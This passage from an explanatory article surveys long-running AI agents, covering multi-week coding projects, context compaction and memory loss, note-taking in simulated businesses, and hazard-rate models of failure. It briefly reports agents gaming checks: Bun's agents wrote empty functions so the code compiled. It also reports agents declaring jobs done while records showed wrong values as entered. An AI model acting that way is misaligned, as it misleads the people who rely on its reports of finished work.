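| C compiler | 16 parallel agents, fresh sessions | Two weeks | About $20,000 | Designed and revised the tests | Test suites and real programs |
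| Cursor's browser | Hundreds of parallel agents | About a week | Over 1 million lines | Nothing, according to Cursor | Judge agent |
| Bun | Up to 64 parallel agents | 11 days | About $165,000 | One engineer monitored and redirected the work | Existing test suite, reviewer agents |
| Fermat proof | Dozens of parallel agents | 11 days | About 6 billion output tokens | Commented on priorities | Lean and two other checkers |

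Except for MirrorCode and the shooter, these accounts come mainly from companies that sell the models or tools involved. The companies chose which projects to publish, and there is no record of how many similar runs they abandoned. MirrorCode gives better evidence about failures because Epoch AI counts every attempt.

### Why tests keep a run on course

Rahman and colleagues found that failing tests let programming agents recover from mistakes they had missed, and the same thing happens repeatedly in these longer runs. Even if an agent has assumed for days that a broken function works, a test will still fail.

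Tests also reduce how much an agent has to remember. A new session on the C compiler started with no memory of the previous week, but it could run the tests to find what was broken. When the agents first compiled Bun in Rust, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the harness used them as a to-do list for 64 agents. Once Bun's test suite was running on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

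The tests have to suit an agent with a limited context window. Carlini's tests print only a few lines and save the details to a file, because thousands of lines of output would fill the window. He also found that Claude has little sense of time and will spend hours running tests instead of making progress, so he added a fast option that runs a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always gets the same sample, so it can tell when its own change has broken something. The samples differ between agents and together cover all the tests.

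An agent can still pass a check without doing the job. The Bun agents' empty functions, for example, made the code compile. Carlini warns that an agent with a flawed test will solve the wrong problem, and that people too easily assume a job is done once the tests pass.

A shop has no equivalent of the tests that can catch a coding agent's mistakes. A vending agent gets no error message when it overlooks a better product, and a café can sell bread all day while its manager forgets tomorrow's order. Success on a long coding run is therefore weak evidence that the same model could run a shop for as long, even if the shop's individual tasks are much easier.

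### What gets worse as the project grows

Near the end of the compiler project, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini introduced stricter automatic checks on every change, but the problem returned when he tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities. About a fifth of the issues in the shooter game also reopened after the system had closed them.

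The size of the project can explain this, even if agents don't get worse the longer they run. At ten tokens per line, a 100,000-line compiler is about a million tokens, five times the size of a 200,000-token context window. In every session, the agent therefore works on code it has mostly not read, and the unread part grows with the project. A new agent starting on the last day would have the same difficulty. Testing whether long runs themselves make agents worse would require giving the same unfinished project to an agent that has worked on it for days and to one that is new to it.

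Code structure also suffers, in ways that tests rarely detect. Agents often reimplement code that already exists elsewhere in the project. Carlini assigned one agent to merge these duplicates and another to criticise the overall design, but he still rates the code as reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. Bun's agents had an advantage because they copied an existing design file by file, whereas the compiler agents had to make most design decisions themselves.

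### Why a long run proves little

A slow agent runs longer than a fast one on the same task, and an agent that repeats itself without making progress may run longest of all. The o3-mini vending agent that got stuck announcing the next day is an extreme case. Carlini's script starts new sessions forever, whether or not they achieve anything. A badly configured disk wasted part of Bun's 11 days, because one slow search could block all reads and writes for minutes. In MirrorCode, the 19-day run failed, while the 14-hour run came within one test of a perfect score.

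A run's duration also doesn't show how much human help the agent needed. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. That figure leaves out tasks on which an agent needed help and still failed.

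Progress during a run is better evidence. On a set of difficult software tasks, Yan and colleagues compared the results after each of ten loops with one another and with a single ordinary attempt. The result after loop 3 won 39% of its comparisons, rising to 76% after loop 9 and then slipping to 73% after loop 10. The system kept improving well past the point where most benchmarks stop, although it may have been levelling off by the end.

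The Fermat agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and about 29,500 by the eleventh. Their daily output roughly doubled in the second half of the run, whereas several MerchantBench agents did less and less as their simulated year went on. Theorem counts are a crude measure, since some theorems take far more work than others. The Fermat agents always had a list of unproved statements to work from, which the MerchantBench agents lacked.

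## What happens when an agent's memory fills up, and how does it carry on?

An agent can run into two problems with its context window. The window can fill up, so that the harness has to remove something before the agent can continue. Long before that, the model's answers can get worse as its input grows. A larger window takes longer to fill, but it also allows longer inputs, so it may not improve the answers.

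### Worse answers with room to spare

To isolate the effect of length, a test must give a model the same question and relevant facts each time and change only the amount of other text. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du and colleagues, 2025), in which accuracy dropped by 13.9% to 85% even though the input still contained everything relevant. Researchers call this decline context rot. The range is too wide to give much idea of how much accuracy a particular agent would lose.

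A working agent that keeps more of its history has a longer context but also more information, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had a coding harness compact the history at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens, the compaction point made no measurable difference to how well they reproduced research papers (the PaperBench benchmark) or rebuilt existing programs. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it compacted at 260,000 or later.

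GPT-5.3-Codex therefore did better with longer inputs, probably because it lost less to compaction. At the lowest setting the OpenAI models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average, and at the highest no more than about twice. The two effects work in opposite directions, so the other models' flat results could mean that neither does much harm or that they cancel out. Salle and colleagues ran only a handful of tasks, each twice per setting, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

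### Fifty handovers

Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its history at every step. A 200,000-token window fills after 100 steps, and a run of 5,000 steps needs about 50 handovers, in which a summary or a set of notes takes the place of the full history. (The true number is slightly higher. If the replacement itself takes up 20,000 tokens, each later window fills after 90 steps and the run needs 55 handovers.)

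If each handover keeps a given fact with probability *p*, independently of the others, the fact survives *n* handovers with probability *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.98 and *n* = 50,

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

An agent that loses 2% of its facts at each handover will retain only about 36% of its original facts after about fifty handovers. For a fact to have a 90% chance of surviving them all, each handover would have to preserve it 99.8% of the time. With a million-token window, the run would need only about ten handovers, and the agent would retain about 82% of its original facts at the same 2% loss rate.

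Real summaries lose some facts more often than others. Suppose a summary always keeps half of the facts, because they look important, and keeps each of the others with probability 0.96. The average chance of a fact surviving the first handover is still 0.98, but 56% of the facts survive all 50. The facts most at risk are those that seem unimportant when the model writes the summary, such as the delivery date of an order that isn't due for weeks.

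Compaction does not restore lost facts. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each compaction works on the output of the previous one, and Salle and colleagues found that a task's rules drop out of the summaries cumulatively in this way.

Writing the fact to a file protects it from this loss, since compacting the history doesn't change the file. But the fact is useful only if the agent reads the file. If only the summary mentions the file, that mention has to survive the same 50 handovers, so the chance that the agent still knows about the file at the end is again 36%. This is roughly what happened to Luna's attendance policy. A harness can prevent this by loading the file automatically or by naming it in the standing instructions, which compaction leaves in place.

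### Dropping old text

Some harnesses do nothing when the context window fills up. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, mini-swe-agent crashes when this happens, while SWE-agent keeps the first tool result and the most recent few and leaves out those in between.

Deletion takes little compute and can't introduce false statements, but it can remove information the agent still needs, such as the only record of a promise to a customer, while keeping three pages of yesterday's stock report. A milder version deletes only the results of old tool calls and keeps a record that the agent made them. The agent can repeat a call if it needs the result, unless the file or web page has changed. Salle and colleagues found that adding this step to ordinary compaction made little difference on PaperBench.

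In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how deleting an agent's history affects its accuracy when it searches for answers on the web or in a large collection of documents. They used 150 questions from each of three benchmarks. Whenever the history reached 30% of the context window, the harness deleted all of it, deleted all but the last three turns, or replaced it with a summary. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for these methods and for their own, SelfCompact.

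| | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 36.6 | 54.6 | 48.9 |
| Delete everything | 38.2 | 57.5 | 52.1 |
| Keep the last three turns | 41.2 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| Summary at 30% of the window | 41.5 | 59.3 | 54.7 |
| SelfCompact | 46.4 | 63.9 | 59.2 |

Even discarding everything the agent had found worked better than doing nothing. This comparison doesn't separate the two problems with the context window, because an agent without a remedy both worked from an ever longer history and had to stop once the window was full. More surprisingly, keeping three turns worked about as well as a summary. Forgetting does less harm in search tasks because the agent can search for a lost result again.

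### Compaction and what it loses

In compaction, the harness counts the tokens in the history and, when the count passes a threshold, prompts the model to summarise its goal, what it has done, what went wrong and what it plans to do next. The harness then opens a new context with the standing instructions, the summary and sometimes the last couple of steps, and the agent continues from there.

Summarizing is difficult because the model has to decide what to keep before it is clear what the agent will need. Chen and colleagues describe an agent looking for a first name shared by two people. It had partly checked "Tom" and still had to check "Declan" and "Brian". The summary listed only Declan and Brian as still to be checked, so the agent never went back to Tom, the right answer. In another run, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave those in a second file alone.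 The summary turned this into an instruction to remove them everywhere, and the agent broke the code.

Omissions like the missing Tom made up about 90% of the compaction failures in the tests. They are hard to notice because the agent's next steps follow sensibly from the summary, so anyone who reads only the later part of the log will see nothing wrong.

*AutoCompact* (2026) warns that even with a correct summary, agents may explore the same code again or ignore the next action that their own summary sets out. Some tasks can't be summarised at all. Salle and colleagues cite a compaction agent built on GPT-5 that scored 70.5 on a search benchmark but 0.1 on a test whose answers depend on almost every line of the input.

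### Choosing the moment, checking the summary, training the writer

Of the coding agents covered in *Inside the Scaffold*, only Cline lets the model decide when to compact its context, and only Gemini CLI checks its own summaries. Researchers have since worked on both ideas and on training models to write better summaries.

SelfCompact lets the model decide when to compact its history, but gives it written conditions for the decision. The harness adds these conditions to the prompt at regular intervals. The model should compact if it has just settled a sub-question or is nearing an answer, and continue if it is stuck or in the middle of a derivation. It has to quote evidence from its history for its decision. If it chooses to continue, the harness removes the whole exchange from the history.

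In the search tests, this method scored about five points more than summaries at a fixed threshold, and each question cost roughly half as much as with no remedy. The gain depended on the written conditions. When GLM-4.7-Flash could compact at any point without following them, its average fell from 46.4% to 41.0%, slightly below its score with the fixed threshold.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also report that SelfCompact scored up to 18.1 points higher on competition mathematics than an agent without compaction, but that agent stopped after 16,000 tokens while SelfCompact used about 93,000. On the same test, SelfCompact scored 7.4 points higher than fixed-interval summaries, which used almost as many tokens. When one small model summarised its work on mathematics problems, its answer changed from wrong to right in 1,486 cases and from right to wrong in 1,009.

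Slipstream checks a summary before the agent relies on it. While the model writes the summary, the agent continues from its full history for an average of two to four more steps. A judge, usually the same model, then compares the summary with those steps. It checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent went on to use and supports the same plan. If something is missing, the harness repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

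Compared with ordinary compaction, Slipstream raised the success rate by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on BrowseComp, a test of web research. When Chen and colleagues kept the parallel work but left out the check, the success rate on the programming problems was about the same as with ordinary compaction, so the gain on those problems came from the check.

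The Slipstream experiments used two fairly small models, and on the programming problems they compacted the context at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, far earlier than most harnesses do. Slipstream's check also looks only a few steps ahead. In the programming runs, 88% of summary errors first changed the agent's behaviour within three steps. But an agent running a shop may not need a supplier's terms until hundreds of steps later, and the check would not detect that the summary had left them out.

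Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, train the model itself. They first found that changing only the model that wrote a programming agent's summaries moved the agent's score between 49.0% and 55.5%. In training, a model attempts programming tasks in a small context window and can compact up to three times. If the final solution works, reinforcement learning makes both the actions and the summaries that led to it more likely. The table shows how GLM-4.5-Air did at each stage, with compaction used in every test.

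| | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Trained without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| Trained with compaction, but not on the summaries | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |

The total gain is 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Of the 6.6 points, 2.7 came from ordinary training, 2.0 from practice with compacted histories and 1.9 from training on the summaries. This split is approximate because the individual gains are not much larger than the variation between test runs. The trained model wrote longer and more detailed summaries. Li, Hou and colleagues say the method is now used to train GLM-5.2, one of the models that ran a shop in MerchantBench.

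A single reward at the end of a run is less informative after 50 compactions than after three, because it can't show which summaries helped and which did harm. *RECAP* (2026) therefore adds a training signal that evaluates each compaction directly.

All these gains come from open models, and the best models may have less to gain. Salle and colleagues compared the default summary with four simpler alternatives on frontier models. None did better and some did worse, though they didn't test these three methods. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's barely changed.

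Their explanation is that such benchmarks don't test compaction hard, because the goal never changes and the agent's work stays on disk. The agent can reread its own files after a poor summary. This also helps explain how projects like the C compiler continued through thousands of handovers. A test in which the agent can't recover what it lost would probably show larger differences between methods.

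### Notes and searchable stores

An agent can also write down important facts as it works and read them again later. Unlike a summary, a note doesn't have to cover everything at once, and the agent can write it while the details are still in its context. But notes leave out whatever the agent didn't think worth recording, and they go out of date unless someone corrects them. An agent can also keep too many notes, as Opus 4.8 did in Vending-Bench 2, where it had a dozen that overlapped.

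When notes become too long to read in full, a harness can put them in a searchable store. The usual method converts each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the agent's query, and returns the entries whose numbers are closest to the query's. Some systems also give more weight to recent or important entries.

A store of this kind can hold far more than a context window, but the agent has to know that there is something to search for. Luo and colleagues note that outdated information often remains close in meaning to the query, so an agent that looks up the price of cola may get last month's price. They also report that agents perform worse when their stores grow without limit, because old errors stay in them and affect later work. Keeping a store useful therefore requires deciding what to delete.

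Saving everything doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that doesn't know what it has forgotten has little reason to look it up. As one alternative, Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. On PaperBench this made little difference to the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

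### Starting again with a progress file

Anthropic's harness for long-running coding agents ends the session instead of shortening its history. In the next session, the agent works out the state of the project from a progress file and the version history, which records every saved change to the code.

Starting each session with a fresh context keeps inputs short, which should limit context rot. It also prevents confused reasoning from carrying over into the next session unless someone wrote it down. The version history is more reliable than a summary because it contains the actual code changes, so an agent can check its notes against them.

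But a new session loses everything that the files don't contain. If an agent spends three hours on an approach and abandons it, the saved code may not show the attempt, and the next agent may try it again. Even a written reminder can fail, as it did with the temporary storage limit in Bun.

The method suits programming because the code itself records most of the work. An agent that runs a shop would need similar records of its orders, promises and decisions, like the customer database and inventory that Claudius eventually got.

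### Eighty-nine tasks in one session

*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) proposes structured context eviction, a method that deletes old text according to what it was for. The agent divides its work into episodes as it goes. In an exploration episode, it gathers information, for example by searching code, and finishes with a short description of what it learned. In an action episode, it names the explorations it is relying on and then changes something, such as a file.

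When the history exceeds 80,000 tokens, the harness deletes text until the history fits. It starts with the oldest action episode, because the edited file is still on disk. It can cut text from an exploration only after deleting every action that relied on it. It removes the model's reasoning first, then search results, then file contents, and finally the whole episode. It never deletes the user's messages. No model has to write a summary of the whole history, but the method depends on the agent labelling its episodes correctly. If the agent doesn't name an exploration, the harness may delete it too early.

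Semenov and Dorofeev had GPT-5.4 do all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 one after another in a single session. The session processed more than 80 million tokens and cost about $55. Over five runs, the agent solved an average of 68.25% of the tasks, compared with 68.40% when each task had its own session. On three other benchmarks, the single session scored three points higher on one, about three points lower on another, and the same on the third. A simple calculation for five runs of 89 tasks gives a margin of error of about six points, so the main test could have missed a modest loss.

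The 80 million tokens presumably include the same text again each time the model reads it. Each call uses at most 80,000 tokens, so there were at least 1,000 calls, or about eleven per task.

The tasks did not depend on one another, so, as Semenov and Dorofeev say, the agent could succeed at each one without remembering the one before. The agent with separate sessions forgot everything between tasks, which would not have hurt its performance. The result is evidence that leftovers from dozens of finished tasks need not confuse a model if the harness keeps the active history short. It provides very little evidence about whether the agent could still use a fact from task 3 in task 80.

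A smaller study used tasks that did build on one another. GPT-5.4 worked through three or four related changes to each of three real programs, once with structured eviction and once with ordinary compaction. Both runs completed all the tasks for Excalidraw, a drawing application, and Redis, a database. On the Linux kernel, the agent had to add a new function, make its output available elsewhere in the system, build the kernel and test the result in an emulator. Both runs completed the first three.

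The compacted summary described what the new function did but left out details needed to connect it to the rest of the system, so the agent relying on the summary had to study the code again. The agent with structured eviction still had those details, but it later got stuck in a loop while setting up the emulator and needed human help. The other agent also struggled at that point. Structured eviction cost 23% less. With one run per program and condition, these results don't show that either method makes success more likely.

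In coding work, the agent can find much of what it loses again, but this takes time. When Semenov and Dorofeev lowered the limit to about 50,000 tokens, accuracy didn't measurably fall, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent kept exploring the same code.

### A startup run from notes

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent rely much more on its notes. The agent runs a simulated startup for a year with $200,000, eight employees and a choice of contracts from six clients. A full run takes hundreds of turns, but the harness keeps only the latest 20. The agent has a scratchpad, which the harness includes in the prompt on every turn.

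About a third of the clients are traps. They offer good money, but once the agent accepts a contract, the work grows to at least three times the stated amount. The company then almost always misses the deadline and pays a penalty of 35% of the fee. These clients aren't labeled, so the agent has to notice that their contracts keep failing and remember to avoid them.

Twelve models each played the game three times. The table lists them in order of average final funds and gives a range where a model's result can be inferred only from its place in the ranking.

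| | Average final funds | Bankruptcies in 3 runs | Notes per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 0 | 10.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | over $394,000 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $103,000–200,000 | 1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $103,000–200,000 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 | 4.6 |
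| Qwen 3.5-397B | $14,000–103,000 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14,000–103,000 | 2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $14,000–103,000 | 2 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 | 0.4 |

He and colleagues call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success. The three best models wrote far more notes than most of the others, and they took contracts from the bad clients at about a quarter of the rate of the next-best model. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between notes and funds, which compares only the order of the models, is 0.66. Among the nine models below the top three it is 0.33, so the relationship depends heavily on the top three. Those three were also more thorough in other ways, such as inspecting contracts before accepting them, and better models may simply take more notes and work more thoroughly.

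The agent could also recover information that had dropped out of the window by looking up its record of successes and failures with each client, which it could do at any time. Even an agent that wrote no notes could therefore have identified the bad clients. Gemini 3 Flash wrote about two notes per run and repeated the same few commands every turn. It accepted twelve contracts from bad clients and failed all of them, but still made a profit.

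Keeping more history helped only up to a point. He et al. repeated the game with four of the models, letting them keep 30, 40 and 50 turns of history. Three did best with 30, and GPT-5.4 Mini more than doubled its funds, but GPT-5.4 did best with 20, and every model got worse beyond its best setting. Vending-Bench's small test with GPT-4o mini had also found that more memory could hurt. Neither experiment isolates the effect of length, because the agents with more history also had more information.

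The content of the models' notes, and whether the models followed them, mattered more than how often they wrote them. Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run. By around turn 25 it had started a list of clients to avoid, although in one run it later accepted a contract from a client on the list. In two-thirds of all runs, the notes contained no such list.

On turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether its staff could finish a contract in time, and a rule to take one contract at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four contracts without inspecting them. It also stopped updating its notes, which still showed $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt. Grok 4.20 wrote in its notes that it had a month's money left, then took on work from a client whose contracts had always failed. The harness showed the models their notes on every turn, so a failure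 to read them doesn't explain these mistakes.

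## Does the risk of failure grow the longer an agent runs?

An agent that runs for longer has more chances to go wrong, so long runs fail more often than short ones even if the risk at each step stays the same. That risk could also rise during a run. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next step or minute, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. An agent whose hazard rate rose during a run would be ageing, meaning that step 5,000 would be riskier than step 50 even if the work was no harder.

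### A half-life for agents

The simplest model assumes a constant hazard rate, λ. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

S(t) = e^(−λt)

which is also the formula for radioactive decay. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks completes 64% of two-hour tasks. The model also fixes how far apart an agent's time horizons are. The 80% horizon must be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth of it.

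Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's data fit this model. He drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and found that they fit the results about as well as METR's own curves, even though they have one adjustable number instead of two. He didn't run a formal statistical test. If the model is right, an agent's 50% horizon is its half-life, measured by how many minutes the tasks take humans.

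Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and an agent that fails any one of them fails the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If this is right, agents don't become more error-prone as they go, but they are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that take 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard rate would predict only 0.4% success, though Ord puts the figure at 6.25%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing failed subtasks, but he also pointed out that the data combine people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

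### The case for a falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here *s* sets the time scale and *k* sets the shape. The hazard is constant when *k* = 1, rises when *k* is above 1, and falls when *k* is below 1. Hamilton found values of *k* below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up his earlier hypothesis.

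We can also calculate the Weibull shape parameter k from two published horizons, because the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon equals 0.32^(1/k). METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 27 minutes at 80% and 289 minutes at 50%. Their ratio is about 0.09, far below the 0.32 that a constant hazard (k = 1) would give.

| | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio | Weibull shape *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
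| Constant hazard | | | 0.32 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 figures | 15 min | 59 min | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2026 figures | 20 min | 55 min | 0.36 | 1.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original figures | 27 min | 289 min | 0.09 | 0.48 |

With *k* = 0.48, the hazard falls by about 30% each time the task length doubles. But the two rows for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show how unreliable such an estimate is. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports the newer figures, which come from METR's re-analysis of the same tasks and imply a slightly rising hazard instead of a falling one. Hamilton's fit to the full data also gave Opus 4.5 a *k* close to that of other models, which puzzled Ord, who had expected the wide gap between its horizons to produce a lower one.

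Part of the problem is that METR reads both horizons off the same logistic curve. If we interpret this curve as survival over time, its formula makes the hazard fall eventually, whatever the data. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for the other seven. The two curves are nearly identical in the middle but differ widely at the ends, where there are few data. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does.

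### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Even a perfectly measured curve of this kind wouldn't show that agents become less likely to fail the longer they run. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 160 minutes. The hazard is constant within every task. The success rate drops from 100% on the shortest tasks to 73% on 10-minute ones, a relative loss of 27%. It drops from 35.6% on 80-minute tasks to 34.0% on 90-minute ones, a relative loss of under 5%. The hazard appears to have fallen by more than 80%, but only because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks of that length, so almost all its successes are on easy ones.

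Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Hamilton warns that length and difficulty are hard to separate in METR's data. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that when METR's curve is as shallow as the one for Opus 4.5, either a mixture of constant hazards or a mixture of tasks in which the hazard rises can produce it exactly. More data of the same kind can't distinguish the two, because each task has only one length and nobody sees how the same task would go if it were longer.

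The horizontal axis is another obstacle because it shows human time. A task that takes a person five hours may take an agent 40 steps or 400, so the hazard per human minute can fall while the hazard per step rises.

### Two short runs against one long one

Zhao gets around the problem by using METR's repeated runs of each agent on each task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run succeeds. This holds even if tasks differ in difficulty, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so the long run should succeed more often than both short runs do, and less often if the hazard rises.

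Zhao found no model with a clearly falling hazard in METR's two public data releases. In the older release, the hazard seemed to rise for all five frontier models, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times to avoid counting a shared technical fault as agreement. In the newer release, the same comparison was possible for five frontier models, and the hazard seemed to rise for three of them. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, the hazard did not seem to rise for any of the newer release's ten frontier models.

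A rising hazard in this test doesn't necessarily mean ageing either. An agent may always succeed on some tasks and always fail on the rest. The GPT-5 agent was this consistent on about two-thirds of the tasks in one range of lengths. Two short runs by such an agent nearly always have the same result, so both succeed almost as often as one does, and the test shows a steeply rising hazard. The simpler explanation is that some tasks are beyond the agent, and that a task twice as long for a person is more than twice as hard for the agent. Zhao accepts both readings. The paper is a single-author preprint, and it relies on assumptions about the tasks that METR's data can't confirm. Zhao reports using AI assistants for much of the mathematics and checking it personally.

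### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that, unlike METR's tasks, held difficulty fixed and varied only the number of turns. Each model had a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its value, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge the model needed, and each word determined what to do, so the model had nothing to plan.

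All but the smallest models, with about 4 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn, but larger models lasted for more turns. Even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

Part of this is ordinary compounding. With a constant accuracy *p* per step and no recovery, the number of steps an agent completes half the time is

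H = ln 0.5 / ln p

which gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point makes the run ten times as long, which is why the researchers argue that small improvements on short tests can hide large ones on long tasks.

However, the accuracy fell as the turns went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the right value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. So the models were making new mistakes more often, even though the steps were no harder.

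Accuracy might have fallen because the history grew longer, as in context rot, or because the model imitated its own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong while keeping the history the same length, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both causes reduced accuracy. When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a text full of mistakes.

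If this is right, the risk of failure rises after an error, not simply with time. An agent that has made no mistakes by turn 100 may be nearly as reliable as it was at the start, while one that made several early on is more likely to fail. Average accuracy over many runs would decline as the runs went on, whether errors or time raised the risk.

### What reasoning changes

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the answer right rather than merely continue the text. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have weakened those turns' influence.

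Gemma3 models told to reason step by step still did worse when their history contained errors. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks made its context window fill up sooner. Showing the model only its most recent turns also helped, but this task suits that method unusually well because the model needs only the latest total from its past.

Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one answer. Without it, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six values at once. GPT-5, using reasoning, completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5 made about one in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. These figures come from single answers, so they are weak evidence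 about a run of several days.

The main limitation is that adding numbers is not much like running a shop or writing a compiler. To look for self-conditioning in more realistic work, the researchers read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them looked like self-conditioning, for example an agent endlessly rephrasing the same search. They admit that such judgements are subjective, and an agent may also repeat itself because it can't find a better approach.

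### Newer models and uncorrected errors

Nobody seems to have published the same error-injection test on the frontier models of 2026. These models are probably less prone to self-conditioning than the models that failed the test, because they normally reason before they act, but this is an inference from one family of small models.

The closest recent evidence is mixed. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model carry out MD5, a standard way to compute a file's checksum, through 196 tool calls, each dependent on the last. It presents the result as evidence against the idea that compounding errors set a hard limit on how long a task can be. With 99% accuracy per step and no recovery from mistakes, only 14% of such runs would be free of errors.

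In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how editing an agent's history affects its later work. In one of their benchmarks, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up the right entry for each square. They froze 319 runs at a point where the agent had entered a wrong value, edited the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They then measured how many of the next few unfinished squares ended up correct.

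| Change to the history | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A neutral note | 51% |
| A note pointing out the error and giving the right value | 66% |
| The wrong entry rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

In the last case, the wrong value was still in the grid. On Sinha and colleagues' account, a history with fewer visible errors should help, but here it made things worse. In the adding task, errors persist only in the history, so correcting the history removes them. An agent's mistakes also persist in files, orders and databases, and if its history has been cleaned, it can't see the evidence it needs to repair them.

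Agents also produced such misleading histories without any editing. Pakhomov and colleagues took their cases from 1,350 runs, of which 1,074 ended with the agent declaring the job done. In 393 of those 1,074, the grid held a wrong value that the agent's records showed as successfully entered.

### What recovery does to the odds

The half-life model treats the first serious error as the end of the run. In practice, an agent can notice and repair a mistake, so the risk of failure has to be calculated differently.

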